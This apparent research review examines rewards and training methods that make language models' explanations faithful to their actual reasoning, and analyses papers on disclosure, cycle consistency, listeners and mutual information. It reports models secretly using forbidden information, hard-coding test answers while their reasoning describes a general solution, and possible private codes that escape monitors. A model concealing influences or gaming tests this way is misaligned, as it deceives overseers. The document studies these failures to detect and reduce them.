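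These references accurately describe what the program did, so imitating them should help a model write matching explanations. But they don't record what the model itself did, and it may have recognized a familiar function and guessed the result instead of going through the loop step by step as the interpreter did.

### How a verifier can train words without a gradient

Imitation needs someone to write the right explanation in advance, whereas reinforcement learning needs only a way to score explanations. A program such as a proof checker can provide the score. Its result doesn't change smoothly with the text and so has no useful gradient, but the *policy gradient* can be estimated without differentiating the result.

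Let P(*o*) be the probability that the model writes explanation *o*, and R(*o*) the reward the explanation receives. The aim, which *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) gives as the common basis of these methods, is to maximize the expected reward:

J = Σ P(*o*) R(*o*)

The sum runs over every explanation the model could write. When the weights change, the probabilities change, but the reward for any given text stays the same. The gradient is therefore

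∇J = Σ R(*o*) ∇P(*o*)

The derivative of log P is the derivative of P divided by P, so ∇P(*o*) = P(*o*) ∇log P(*o*). Substituting this gives

∇J = Σ P(*o*) R(*o*) ∇log P(*o*)

The gradient of the expected reward is the average, over the model's own explanations, of the reward R times the gradient of the explanation's log-probability. Developers can estimate it by sampling a few explanations, scoring them, and averaging these products. This doesn't require the derivative of R, so the verifier can be any program that returns a number.

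Because log P(*o*) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the explanation's tokens, each update resembles imitation training on the model's own text, with a weight that depends on the score. Unlike the surface bottleneck in the code experiment, a policy gradient uses a score for the finished text.

Raw rewards make this estimate noisy. Developers usually subtract a *baseline*, such as the average reward, so that training raises the probability of better-than-average explanations and lowers that of the rest. A fixed baseline doesn't change the expected gradient, because the probabilities always add up to one and their gradients therefore add up to zero. Some methods train a second network, called a *critic*, to estimate the baseline. *Group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO, does without one, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, by comparing several responses to the same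 prompt. If their rewards have mean μ and standard deviation σ, response *i* receives the *advantage*

A*ᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − μ)/σ

In practice, GRPO also limits how far one update can change the probabilities and adds a KL penalty.

### Four explanations of one program

Suppose a model writes four explanations of selection sort, and a program gives a reward of 1 to each one that states the right running time.

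| Explanation | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| "Repeatedly finds the minimum, in O(n²) time." | 1 | 1.73 |
| "Computes the sum of a list in O(n) time." | 0 | −0.58 |
| "Computes the sum of a list in one pass, O(n)." | 0 | −0.58 |
| "Adds up the elements in linear time." | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433, so the successful explanation gets 0.75/0.433 = 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. (Software that divides by *n* − 1 when it computes the standard deviation would give 1.5 and −0.5.)

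As a further simplification, suppose the model chooses at one position between "minimum", with probability 25%, and "sum", with probability 75%. One sample contains "minimum" and three contain "sum". The successful sample pushes the score of "minimum" up by 1.73 × (1 − 0.25) = 1.30. Each failed sample pushes it up by another 0.58 × 0.25 = 0.14, because making "sum" less likely makes "minimum" more likely. The average increase over the four samples is 0.43. Unlike with a consistency loss, the direction is right here because the rewarded text contained "minimum".

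The reward doesn't identify which words affected it, so every token in the first explanation has the same advantage of 1.73, including "repeatedly" and the comma. If the second explanation had contained an accurate sentence about memory, training would have made that sentence less likely too. Over many samples, these accidental changes tend to cancel out, while words that affect the reward become consistently more or less likely.

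### When no sample succeeds

If all four explanations fail, or all four succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that group.

If each explanation matches with probability *p*, independently of the others, a group of *G* contains at least one matching explanation with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*G*.

| Share of explanations that match | 4 samples | 16 samples | 64 samples |
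|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 55% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 19% | 56% | 96% |
| 1% | 4% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 6% |

The first row uses the rate at which explanations in one run of the code experiment gave the right time complexity. At that rate, nearly every group of 16 samples would have something to reinforce. At a 1% success rate, about 85% of groups would be wasted because they contained no successes. A rare success does count for more, since one success among 16 samples has an advantage of 3.87.

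An average success rate doesn't show whether training can start. If a model always explains 18% of programs correctly and never the rest, its average is 18%, but no group of attempts at the same program contains both a success and a failure, so training never starts. Developers therefore need to know the success rate for each prompt as well as the average.

Stating the right running time is also much easier than describing the function, which none of the 20 explanations in the manual review did. With only 20 explanations, the true success rate could be as high as about 14%, or so low that no practical number of samples would contain a success.

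Imitating a modest number of good references can make matching explanations common enough for training by reward to work afterwards. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, found that a small amount of supervised training on good reasoning before reinforcement learning led to better reasoning than rewards for correct answers alone. When every sample in a group fails, *MulFeRL* (2026) gives the model written feedback on what went wrong and has it try again, which can produce a success.

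### Rewards that hide an influence

A reward can also make explanations less faithful, especially if it is based only on the text. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B algebra problems and a "math book" containing the solutions, and told it not to use those solutions. They sampled 16 responses to each problem and kept the one with the highest score from a reward model trained on human preferences. Accuracy rose from 75.2% with a single response to 93.6%, while the share of responses in which the model admitted using the book fell from 2.7% to 1.7%.

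The model was using a book it had been told not to use. Without any selection by the reward model, its accuracy was 18.1 points higher when the book contained the right solution than when it contained an unrelated one, but the rate at which it admitted using the book differed by only 1.6 points. The reward model couldn't detect this use. It penalized responses in which the model admitted breaking the instruction and gave high scores to correct responses that didn't mention it. Training the model on these preferences usually widened the gap between how much it used the forbidden information and how much it disclosed.

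Ferreira and colleagues reduced the problem by also giving the reward model the answer the model produced without the forbidden information. If the two answers differed, the reward model could detect that a response that didn't mention the book was misleading.

### Rewarding a model for disclosing what changed its answer

Cheah and colleagues base the entire reward on the same kind of evidence. As in the example of Jordan staying late, a factor is influential if inserting it changes the model's answer. The explanation earns 1 if it mentions an influential factor or leaves out one that had no influence, and 0 otherwise.

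The inserted factor was either a single random word or a user's report of someone's opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", which always favoured a wrong option. Each model had its own datasets, in which exactly half the insertions were influential, so a model that always mentioned the insertion, or never did, would earn an average reward of 0.5.

During training, the model receives the question with the insertion and the answer it gave, then writes 16 explanations. GRPO reinforces those that earned the reward. Training on 6,000 examples took about 60 hours on one consumer graphics card. The results are correlations between the insertion's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. If a model mentions the insertion in about half of cases, a correlation of 0.664 means it is right about whether to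 mention it about 83% of the time.

| Model | Inserted factor | Before | Trained on this factor | Same, new datasets | Trained on the other factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random word | 0.048 | 0.536 | 0.070 | 0.178 |
| Qwen3-8B | Random word | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.093 | 0.208 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | User's report of an opinion | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.246 | 0.057 |
| Qwen3-8B | User's report of an opinion | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.691 | 0.069 |

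Rewards clearly helped the models on the training datasets, but the benefit for random words almost disappeared on new datasets. Cheah and colleagues emphasize the 0.691 result, but it comes from one model and one kind of factor, and Llama reached only 0.246 in the same test.

Training on one factor rarely improved disclosure of the other. The exception was Llama, which trained on opinions and rose from 0.048 to 0.178 on random words, according to the results table in Cheah and colleagues' paper. In their text, they reverse the direction and say that the model trained on random words and then disclosed opinions better. They take this as a sign that it had learned an abstract rule linking influence to disclosure. In the table, however, the model trained on random words scored 0.057 on opinions, hardly different from the 0.038 it started with. The results therefore don't support their argument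 that random words provide the harder and more general lesson.

### Detecting an influence without disclosing it

Cheah and colleagues also tried supervised training. They showed a model both versions of a question and trained it to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the inserted word had changed its decision. The model learned to detect influences on the original datasets. But when it had to explain an answer, it often gave a generic response, such as saying that the word had not affected its decision.

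For opinions, the text reports the same correlations, 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen, for supervised training and again for reward training. According to the tables, both values are from reward training.

| Model | Factor tested | Supervised on random words | Supervised on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Random word | 0.552 | Undefined |
| Qwen3-8B | User's report of an opinion | 0.106 | 0.592 |
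| Llama-3.1-8B | Random word | 0.114 | 0.667 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | User's report of an opinion | 0.623 | 0.271 |

Qwen was good at detecting whichever factor it trained on, as we would expect. Llama's results seem to show that training on one factor mainly helped it detect the other, so someone has probably swapped the labels. If so, Llama scored 0.667 on random words and 0.623 on opinions. Its scores on the training and test questions are also identical to three decimal places, which suggests a copying error. Despite these problems, supervised training probably did improve detection, but the exact size of Llama's improvement is uncertain. Neither model's detection carried over well to new datasets, where the correlations after training were at most 0.132.

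Cheah and colleagues conclude that supervised training teaches detection, while training with rewards teaches disclosure. But their supervised references contained only "Yes" and "No", so the model never saw an explanation that disclosed anything during supervised training. Their result therefore doesn't show what imitation would teach if the references included such explanations.

In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to acknowledge when a hint, such as a professor's opinion about the answer, had influenced them. They then applied reinforcement learning in settings where models earned a high reward for following new kinds of hint to wrong answers. Disclosure rose from 11% to 94%, according to *Beyond the Black Box* (Siegel, 2025), a summary from Scale AI, so imitation can apparently teach disclosure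 when the reference explanations disclose something.

### What the disclosure reward measures

The influence labels come from the model as it was before training. Training changes the model's weights and may also change its decisions, even though the reward applies only to explanations. Suppose "secretly" changed the original model's answer but no longer affects the trained model's. Training still rewards the model for mentioning the word, although a faithful explanation would now leave it out. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge this problem but did not measure how far the decisions had moved. They also say in one place that their evaluation uses the trained model's decisions, and in another that it uses the original model's. If it uses the original model's, the reported correlations show how well the explanations describe that model, not the trained one. Recomputing influence throughout training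 would fix the outdated labels but require more computation.

The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, mainly when they did not mention the insertion. Brevity helps earn the reward because a short text is less likely to mention something by accident, but it also gives the reader less information. Cheah and colleagues checked whether the models had instead learned to copy large parts of the question and found no sign of it.

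The test for a mention is crude, however. It looks for forms of the inserted word, so it misses paraphrases and accepts any appearance of the word, regardless of context. In one example, Remy is in a hurry to give directions, and the insertion changes an option to "give directions in an tutorially organized fashion", which made Llama abandon that option. After training, Llama explained that Remy would give directions quickly "without worrying about making sure they are accurate or organized in a tutorially fashion", and added that clearing one's throat was irrelevant. This explanation rules out all three available options, including the one Llama had chosen, but it still earned the full reward because it contained "tutorially".

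That explanation doesn't match the model's answer, and it omits the odd word's effect on the decision. A stricter reward could require the explanation to state that effect and support the answer.

A model could also earn this reward by learning which insertions usually change answers, without access to its own decision process. One control would be to train Qwen to predict Llama's influence labels and see whether it does so as well as Llama. Li and colleagues ran a test of this kind by comparing models that explain themselves with models that explain other models, although the explanations concerned different questions.

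### Reasoning that contradicts the answer

Rewarding a model for correct answers can make its answers contradict the reasoning written just before them. In *Faithful GRPO*, Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images, to answer questions about where objects are in a scene. Half the reward was for the right answer and half for the right format. Over 1,000 training steps, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 65.1%, but the share of responses whose reasoning contradicted their answer also rose, from 7.4% to 26.1%. In one case, the model argued that the answer was "lamp", then answered "box", which was correct.

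The model may not have needed the reasoning. Before any of this training, it answered 64.2% of the questions correctly without writing any. If it can reach the right answer directly, rewarding that answer does little to keep the reasoning consistent with it.

Contradictions between a model's reasoning and its answer aren't specific to one model or task. *CORA* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined about 719,000 responses from four models during similar training and found contradictions throughout, which often increased as training went on. When the two disagreed, the answer was right more often than the conclusion of the reasoning. *CLARity* (2025) describes several forms of the problem on a legal exam, including reasoning that rejects every option before the model picks one, or endorses one option before the model picks another.

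Kancheti and colleagues trained a model to maximize the usual reward while requiring the reasoning to support the answer in at least 95% of responses with correct answers. A separate language model is given the reasoning and the answer, without the image, and classifies whether the answer follows from the reasoning. Two further conditions require the reasoning to describe the image accurately and to locate objects correctly.

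Each condition has a weight λ. After every batch, training updates it by

λ ← λ + 0.05(τ − *c*)

where τ is the required score and *c* is the score in that batch. If only 75% of the correct responses are consistent, the weight rises by 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01. It falls once the score exceeds 95%, and always stays between 0 and 5. The advantage of each response is its advantage for the task plus the weighted advantages for the conditions:

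A = A_task + λ_C A_C + λ_S A_S + λ_G A_G

C stands for consistency, S for accurate description and G for location. The consistency and description conditions apply only to correct answers, because otherwise the model could satisfy them with coherent arguments for wrong answers.

| Training | Correct answers | Reasoning contradicts answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and format only | 65.2% | 26.1% |
| Consistency and location added to the reward | 65.0% | 4.2% |
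| Consistency and location multiplied into the reward | 63.5% | 19.6% |
| Separate advantages, consistency only | 66.2% | 0.5% |
| Separate advantages, all conditions, fixed weights | 66.3% | 1.1% |
| Separate advantages, all conditions, adaptive weights | 67.2% | 1.7% |

(Kancheti and colleagues give 24.5% in their abstract for the first row's rate of contradiction.)

Adding the extra scores to the reward removed most of the contradictions, and computing a separate advantage for each score removed most of the rest. The adaptive weights, the method's distinctive feature, did not further improve consistency and raised accuracy by only about one point. The evaluation used a different judge model from the one used in training, so the improvement isn't just a result of fitting the training judge.

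Separate advantages help when responses to the same prompt have different consistency scores, because a large difference in correctness no longer hides a small difference in consistency. They don't help when every response has the same consistency score, although the paper uses this case to explain their benefit. GRPO subtracts the mean, so the score cancels whether the advantages are calculated together or separately. For example, five contradictory responses all have a consistency advantage of zero, whatever the weight.

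Despite the method's name, its consistency condition concerns matching, since the judge checks whether the text supports the answer. A model that chose "box" at a glance could pass by arguing for "box" afterwards. Cao and colleagues also rewarded consistency, using a small classifier as the judge. Contradictions became less common in 17 of 20 comparisons, and on one puzzle test the rate fell from 16.3% to 3.4%. The smallest model benefited least. On the same test, it contradicted itself on nearly every problem both before and after training, perhaps because its reasoning rarely reached a conclusion for the answer to match.

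### What a reward for the claim leaves open

In these experiments, the reward for a correct answer left the reasoning free to drift, and the policy gradient explains why. Suppose the model writes an explanation *o*, then a structured claim *c*, and the verifier checks only the claim. The expected gradient on the explanation's words is

Σ P(*o*) V(*o*) ∇log P(*o*)

where V(*o*) is the probability that the model writes a correct claim after that explanation. Training therefore favours an explanation only to the extent that it makes a correct claim more likely.

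In the code experiment, about 98% of the model's claims were correct even when the prose beside them described the wrong function. If V is 0.98 whether the prose describes sorting or summing, the reward doesn't favor either description. Most groups would contain four correct claims, so every advantage would be zero. In the occasional group with one wrong claim, the explanation before that claim would receive an advantage of −1.73 and the other three would receive 0.58 each, regardless of which explanations were accurate.

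If the claim comes before the explanation, the explanation can't affect it, so V is the same for every explanation of that claim and the expected gradient on the explanation's words is zero. The KL penalty may keep the explanation fluent but doesn't make it match the claim.

In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave a small reasoning model news articles and questions about them. The articles supported 67.4% of its answers, but only 6% of its chains of thought had no unsupported sentences. Excluding sentences that hardly mattered to the answer raised that share to only 39%. Training on answers alone made the reasoning worse.

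To fix this, they scored each sentence separately. When the answer is correct, a checking model gives +1 to every sentence that the article supports and −1 to every other sentence, so a false step is no longer rewarded just because the answer is right. They also cut off the reasoning at its first unsupported sentence and had the model continue from there again, which produces two versions that differ only after that point. The share of supported answers, averaged over five datasets, rose from 66.2% to 79.8%.

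A verifier can provide something similar for code if another program extracts statements from the prose. The reward in the selection sort example did this for running time, but it checked nothing else, so it would also have accepted "Computes the sum of a list in O(n²) time". Extraction can also miss correct statements. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that even in mathematics, a checker may reject a correct answer because of its format. Prose allows many more variations. For example, "quadratic", "O(n²)" and "four times the work for twice the list" all make the same claim.

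Each extra statement that the reward covers needs its own extraction rule, and the reward does not constrain sentences that no rule covers. A more general reward measures whether a reader who sees only the explanation can recover the verified output. It would not measure whether the model's answer depended on the explanation, which needs a separate reward.

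## Rewarding explanations from which a reader can recover the result

Several research groups reward an explanation when a second model, the *reader*, can use it to recover something, such as the verified output or the first model's answer to a slightly different question. They do this instead of checking single statements in the explanation, such as the running time.

The easiest way for an explanation to earn this reward is to state the result. For example, any reader could recover O(n²) from "The answer is O(n²)", which explains nothing. A reader that can work out the result alone will also succeed with any explanation, even an empty one. Much of the difference between these methods is in how they handle such cases.

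### From a certificate to text and back

In *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) trained a small system to explain *certificates*, the records that justify a verifier's verdict on whether a process can break a rule. Their certificates concern financial workflows with 207 named states, such as "SanctionsScreening" and "CollateralCheck". One of the six kinds of certificate, an *inductive invariant*, lists a set of states that the workflow cannot leave once inside. If the set contains no unsafe state, the workflow is safe.

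The system works in a cycle. A first network turns the certificate *C* into an explanation *E*. At each position it can generate an ordinary word or copy a state name from the certificate, and the probability of a word *w* combines the two:

P(*w*) = *g* P_vocab(*w*) + (1 − *g*) P_copy(*w*)

The network computes *g* afresh for each word. It is close to zero for state names and close to one for the English around them. A second network then reads only *E* and rebuilds the certificate as *C*′. Finally, a symbolic checker, an ordinary program with fixed rules, breaks both certificates into sets of facts, F(*C*) and F(*C*′), and compares them:

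Soundness = |F(*C*) ∩ F(*C*′)| / |F(*C*′)|

Completeness = |F(*C*) ∩ F(*C*′)| / |F(*C*)|

Soundness is the share of rebuilt facts that were in the original, and completeness is the share of original facts that were rebuilt. Suppose an invariant consists of five states (KYCVerification, SanctionsScreening, CreditCheck, LegalReview and CollateralCheck) and the second network rebuilds exactly what is in the explanation.

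| States the explanation names | Soundness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| All five, plus an invented "StressTest" | 5/6 = 0.83 | 5/5 = 1 |
| Four of the five, plus "StressTest" | 4/5 = 0.8 | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| Four of the five | 4/4 = 1 | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| Only CreditCheck | 1/1 = 1 | 1/5 = 0.2 |

Rodriguez and colleagues mainly report the *soundness rate*, the share of certificates for which *C*′ contains no wrong fact. The first two explanations fail this test and the last two pass, so a network could score well by leaving things out. In practice, the network left out little on average, with a mean completeness of 0.94 under the best single decoding configuration.

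Rodriguez and colleagues call an explanation "faithful" if the certificate can be rebuilt from it. In this report's terms, such an explanation is "matching", because the verifier reached the verdict and the text describes the verifier's certificate, not the network's computation.

### Whether the gradient crosses the text

The training loss has three parts:

L = L_recon + 2 L_cycle + L_unk

L_recon is an imitation loss on reference explanations, L_unk penalizes a token that stands for unknown words, and L_cycle measures the difference between *C* and *C*′. L_cycle can improve the first network only if its gradient passes back from the second network through the explanation, but choosing a word blocks the gradient. For example, a tiny change in the first network's weights might raise the probability of "CreditCheck" from 80% to 80.01%. The chosen word stays the same, so the rebuilt certificate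 does too, and the gradient is zero.

Rodriguez and colleagues write only that "surrogate reconstruction losses" make the process differentiable. They don't say what passes between the networks during training. There are at least three possibilities:

- The second network could receive a blend of word vectors, Σ P(*w*) *e*(*w*), where *e*(*w*) is the vector for word *w*. The blend changes smoothly with the probabilities, so a gradient can pass through it, as in the surface bottleneck of the code experiment.
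- A policy gradient could train the first network using only the checker's score.
- The networks could exchange ordinary words with no such device. L_cycle would then train only the second network, and the first would learn from imitation alone.

The answer affects one of their main safety arguments, which is that the networks have no continuous channel for hidden signals because the explanation consists of discrete words. If training used blends of words, such a channel existed during training, though not afterwards.

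L_cycle's contribution is also unclear. The part of this loss that comes from the checker stopped falling at about 0.30 after ten epochs. Rodriguez and colleagues attribute this to facts that the text cannot convey, but the second network recovered 98% of the facts on average when it read the reference explanations. The plateau could also mean that this part of the loss never reached the first network. They don't report a run without L_cycle, which would help settle the matter.

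Imitation was essential. Removing L_recon in an extension that also rewarded fluency made the first network's text drift until the second could no longer decode it, and the cycle collapsed within two epochs. This contradicts the paper's suggestion elsewhere that cycle consistency could be the only training signal.

### Selecting explanations with the checker

The main result is a soundness rate of 90.0% on 420 test certificates, compared with 76.1% for the best pair of language models. Each pair used one model to write the explanation and one to rebuild the certificate. Rodriguez and colleagues tried all 16 combinations of four models, and the best used Claude Opus 4.5 in both roles.

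| System | Explanations tried per certificate | Soundness rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained networks, best single configuration | 1 | 61.7% |
| Trained networks, best configuration for each type of certificate | 1 | 78.6% |
| Trained networks, selection with the checker | Up to 37 | 90.0% |
| Best pair of language models | 1 | 76.1% |
| Reference explanations, read by the second network | 1 | 96.4% |

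The 37 configurations differ in how they search for likely text and in which saved version of the networks they use. For some types of certificate, the system always uses one configuration, and for the others it runs all 37 and keeps the explanation with the highest completeness. This is legitimate in practice, because anyone who wants a certificate explained already has the certificate. But the same second network and checker both select the explanation and decide whether it passes, so the selection favours text from which this particular network can recover the certificate.

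The language models had no such selection. With one explanation per certificate and one configuration throughout, they beat the trained networks by 14 points. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that 37 attempts by a language model would take about 370 seconds and cost $0.74 per certificate, compared with 0.185 seconds and no fee for their system. Those differences are a good reason to use the small system, but they don't show that its explanations are better. Rodriguez and colleagues had also run all 16 language-model pairs on every certificate, so they could have selected the best result for each one. When they compare running costs, they include the cost of all 16 pairs but use the accuracy of only one.

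The last row of the table is for the reference explanations, which a program produces by filling in 48 templates. The same reader does better with them than with explanations from the networks trained to imitate them. For these certificates, the templates alone would have worked better. The networks would be more useful for certificates that no template covers, but the study didn't test any.

### Listeners that continue the reasoning

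The remaining methods train language models that write their reasoning before answering. Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, call theirs REMUL. A *speaker* model writes its reasoning and an answer *a*. The researchers cut the reasoning off after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines and give each piece, with the question, to three *listener* models, which continue it to answers of their own. The reward is the number of listener answers that agree with the speaker's:

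*r* = Σ_L Σ_*j* **1**[*a*_L,*j* = *a*]

Here L runs over the listeners, *j* runs over the three cuts, and **1**[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The reward therefore ranges from 0 to 9, whether or not the speaker's answer is correct. Cutting off the end prevents the speaker from earning the reward by stating its answer in the last line, but it could still state the answer near the start.

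The speakers were Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, trained with GRPO on 1,250 questions. For each question, the speaker generated five responses and the listeners generated 45 continuations, for a total of about 169,000 continuations over three passes through the data. The table shows Qwen3-14B's averages on four reasoning benchmarks. The last column shows how often the model acknowledged a user's hint when that hint changed its answer.

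| Training | Correct answers | Acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% |
| Agreement with listeners only | 48.1% | 69.9% |
| Correct answers only | 54.0% | 63.6% |
| Both in one reward | 49.8% | 63.7% |
| REMUL: agreement first, then correct answers | 53.0% | 68.4% |

Rewarding agreement alone made the model less accurate, and adding a reward for correct answers didn't solve the problem. The full method therefore adds a separate stage of supervised training that acts only on the answer's tokens.

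The gains in acknowledgment are small. On one benchmark, the rate rose from 56.7% to 59.3%, but this was a change from 34 of 60 answers to 35 of 59. The best evidence comes from a set of logic puzzles with more than 1,200 changed answers, where the rate rose from 67.3% to 70.1%. The test for acknowledgment only checks for phrases such as "I agree" and "Hint". REMUL also made the model slightly more likely to adopt a user's suggestion, from 38.6% of cases to 41.8%.

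The listeners see the question, so they may be able to answer it without the speaker's help. Sivakumaran and colleagues didn't include a control in which the listeners receive no reasoning. The reward may therefore partly favour whichever answer the listeners would have given anyway.

### Predicting answers to altered questions

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, ask a reader, called the *simulator*, to predict how a model would answer a different question from the one it answered. In one example, a woman asks whether she was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut, and the experimenters add a line in which the user suggests that the answer is no. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answers "no" with the added line and "yes" without it. The simulator sees the question with the added line, the model's reasoning and its answer, and has to predict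 what the model would answer without the line.

Before training, the model mentioned the user's opinion in its reasoning but justified the answer by arguing that the offence was minor. After training, it first argued that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." The simulator could predict the "yes" from this reasoning.

A second simulator attempts the same prediction without seeing the reasoning. This shows what a reader could have guessed anyway, which REMUL doesn't measure. Training gives a weight of 5 to examples where the reasoning turned a wrong prediction into a right one, or the reverse.

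In the experiments with added cues, the training is mostly imitation. When the simulator fails, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the reasoning, up to ten times, until the simulator succeeds. Training then raises the probability of the successful version and lowers that of the original:

L = −*R* log P(successful text) − 0.4 *R* log(1 − P(failed text))

*R* is the example's weight. The full formula also includes a small constant that keeps the second logarithm finite. In one comparison, this approach scored 78% after two hours, while reinforcement learning without rewriting took more than ten hours to reach the same score.

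That score combines the share of cue-driven answers the simulator detects (its *recall*) with its rate of false alarms:

√(recall × (1 − false-alarm rate))

It rose by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On one dataset, recall rose from 12% to 87% while false alarms stayed below 3%. The second simulator hardly improved, so the gains came from the reasoning. Hase and Potts measured a gain of 27 points with their method and 5 with the fine-tuning of Turpin and colleagues, which also teaches a model to acknowledge hints. A small run with gpt-oss-20b cost about $6.25 and took two and a half hours.

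The method is much less effective outside this setting. When Hase and Potts used more general alterations, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most, the simulator's accuracy improved by only about two points. On two of the four datasets, the simulator also improved without the reasoning, so the model's answers had simply become easier to predict. Training on cues didn't help with general alterations, or vice versa. Even among cues, the score rose from 34% to 72% for those that favoured an option but only from 53% to 57% for those that argued against one.

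One experiment suggests that the general results were weak because a model can't anticipate every change that someone might make to the question, though it can disclose the effect of a remark it has read. When the cue appeared only in the altered question, the model had to guess which cue to discuss, and its guesses didn't help the simulator.

### Mutual information between reasoning and output

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, use the model itself as the reader. Their reward estimates the *mutual information* between reasoning and output, meaning how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output once the prompt is known. For a prompt *x*, the model writes *n* pairs of reasoning *zᵢ* and output *oᵢ*. The reward for each pair is

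*rᵢ* = (1/|*oᵢ*|) [log P(*oᵢ* | *x*, *zᵢ*) − log((1/*n*) Σₖ P(*oᵢ* | *x*, *zₖ*))]

where |*oᵢ*| is the number of tokens in the output. The first term measures how likely the output is after its own reasoning, and the second how likely it is, on average, after all the reasoning in the group. Suppose a one-token output has a probability of 90% after its own reasoning and 30% after each of three others. The average is 45%, so the reward is log(0.9/0.45) = 0.69. If the output has a probability of 90% after all four, the reward is zero.

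An earlier paper, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), introduced this objective. The objective needs no labels, no separate monitor and no responses beyond those GRPO already samples. However, the model has to score every output in a group after every piece of reasoning in that group, so a group of eight responses requires 64 scores.

The objective gives no reward when a model always gives the same short answer, however good or bad the explanation is. This is an important limitation for verified outputs, because many questions with one right answer will lead a model to answer this way. The programs and conversational replies in several of Anwar and colleagues' experiments vary much more.

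High mutual information also doesn't guarantee that the reasoning means what it seems to mean. A model could write "I will solve this properly" whenever it cheats and "I will cheat" whenever it doesn't, and a reader who knew the code could predict its behaviour perfectly. Anwar and colleagues therefore penalize differences between the trained model's outputs and the original model's outputs after the same reasoning. They apply the reward's gradient only to the reasoning tokens and the penalty's gradient only to the output tokens. They also cap the highest rewards in each group, so that training concentrates on the least informative reasoning.

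One experiment started with a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had learned to cheat on programming problems. It hard-coded the answers to the visible tests, while its reasoning described a general solution. A separate monitor read only the reasoning and tried to detect the cheating.

| Further training | Programs that cheat | Correct programs | Cheating detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
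| Full method | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Without the penalty | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Reward for longer reasoning only | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

After training with the full method, the model cheated less, and when it did cheat, its reasoning disclosed this more often. A judge model rated the program as following the plan in the reasoning in 6.8% of cases before training and 78.6% after. This is strong evidence that the program and the reasoning matched better, although a language model made the comparison, not a verifier.

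Longer reasoning explains little of that result but may explain others. In an experiment on GPT-OSS-120B, earlier training had made the reasoning shorter and less complete. The full method raised the reasoning's quality from 3.48 to 3.66 on a scale from 0 to 4. Adding a length bonus to the reward for correct answers raised it to 3.70, but the reasoning was about 46% longer than with the full method.

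### One explanation under four rewards

We can see how these rewards differ by using each method to score the explanation "221 is 13 × 17", which the model gives after answering "not prime" out of habit.

| Method | What the reader tries to recover | Likely reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle consistency | The verdict, from the explanation alone | High, because the factors imply "not prime" |
| REMUL | The answer, from the question and part of the reasoning | High, because the listeners can also factor 221 |
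| Counterfactual simulation | The model's answer when the question is about 223 | None, because the simulator predicts "prime" and the model answers "not prime" |
| Mutual information | The output, compared across a group of responses | About zero, because the model answers "not prime" after any reasoning |

Only counterfactual simulation detects the habit, and only because the altered question is about 223, which is prime. If it were about 225, which isn't prime, the simulator would predict the model's answer correctly and the explanation would earn the reward. The choice of altered questions therefore determines which kinds of unfaithfulness the training can correct.

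### Conventions that a person would miss

A writer and reader trained together can develop conventions that nobody else understands. For example, the networks that explain certificates could come to use "through" for one set of states and "via" for another, but a person would read both as ordinary words.

Rodriguez and colleagues looked for such a private language by damaging the explanations before the second network read them. Shuffling the words reduced the soundness rate from 61.7% to 6.2%, swapping two state names reduced it to 17.1%, and replacing the content with random tokens reduced it to zero. They say this rules out a private language, but a code made of words would break in the same way. The results show only that the reader uses the words and their order. A better test would give the explanations to a reader that had no part in the training. The same study already used four language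 models as readers, but never gave them the trained network's text. The copied names and the imitation of templates probably provide more protection against a private language than this test demonstrates.

Even without joint training, a reader model may best understand text like its own. Among the 16 language-model pairs, those with the same model in both roles averaged 73.7%, and the mixed pairs averaged 69.7%. REMUL's results are consistent with this. Acknowledgment of hints on two benchmarks rose by 0.6 and 0.7 points when the listeners were three copies of the speaker, and by 2.6 and 2.8 points when they were three different models. Using several kinds of reader should make it harder for an explanation to be judged clear just because it fits one model's habits.

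The risk seems greatest with mutual information, since the reader is the model being trained. Anwar and colleagues also ran the most direct check, giving the original model the trained model's reasoning on the programming problems and having it write the code. The original model solved 47.6% of the problems this way, compared with 12.0% using its own reasoning and 48.2% for the trained model. So the new reasoning hadn't acquired a meaning that only the trained model understood.

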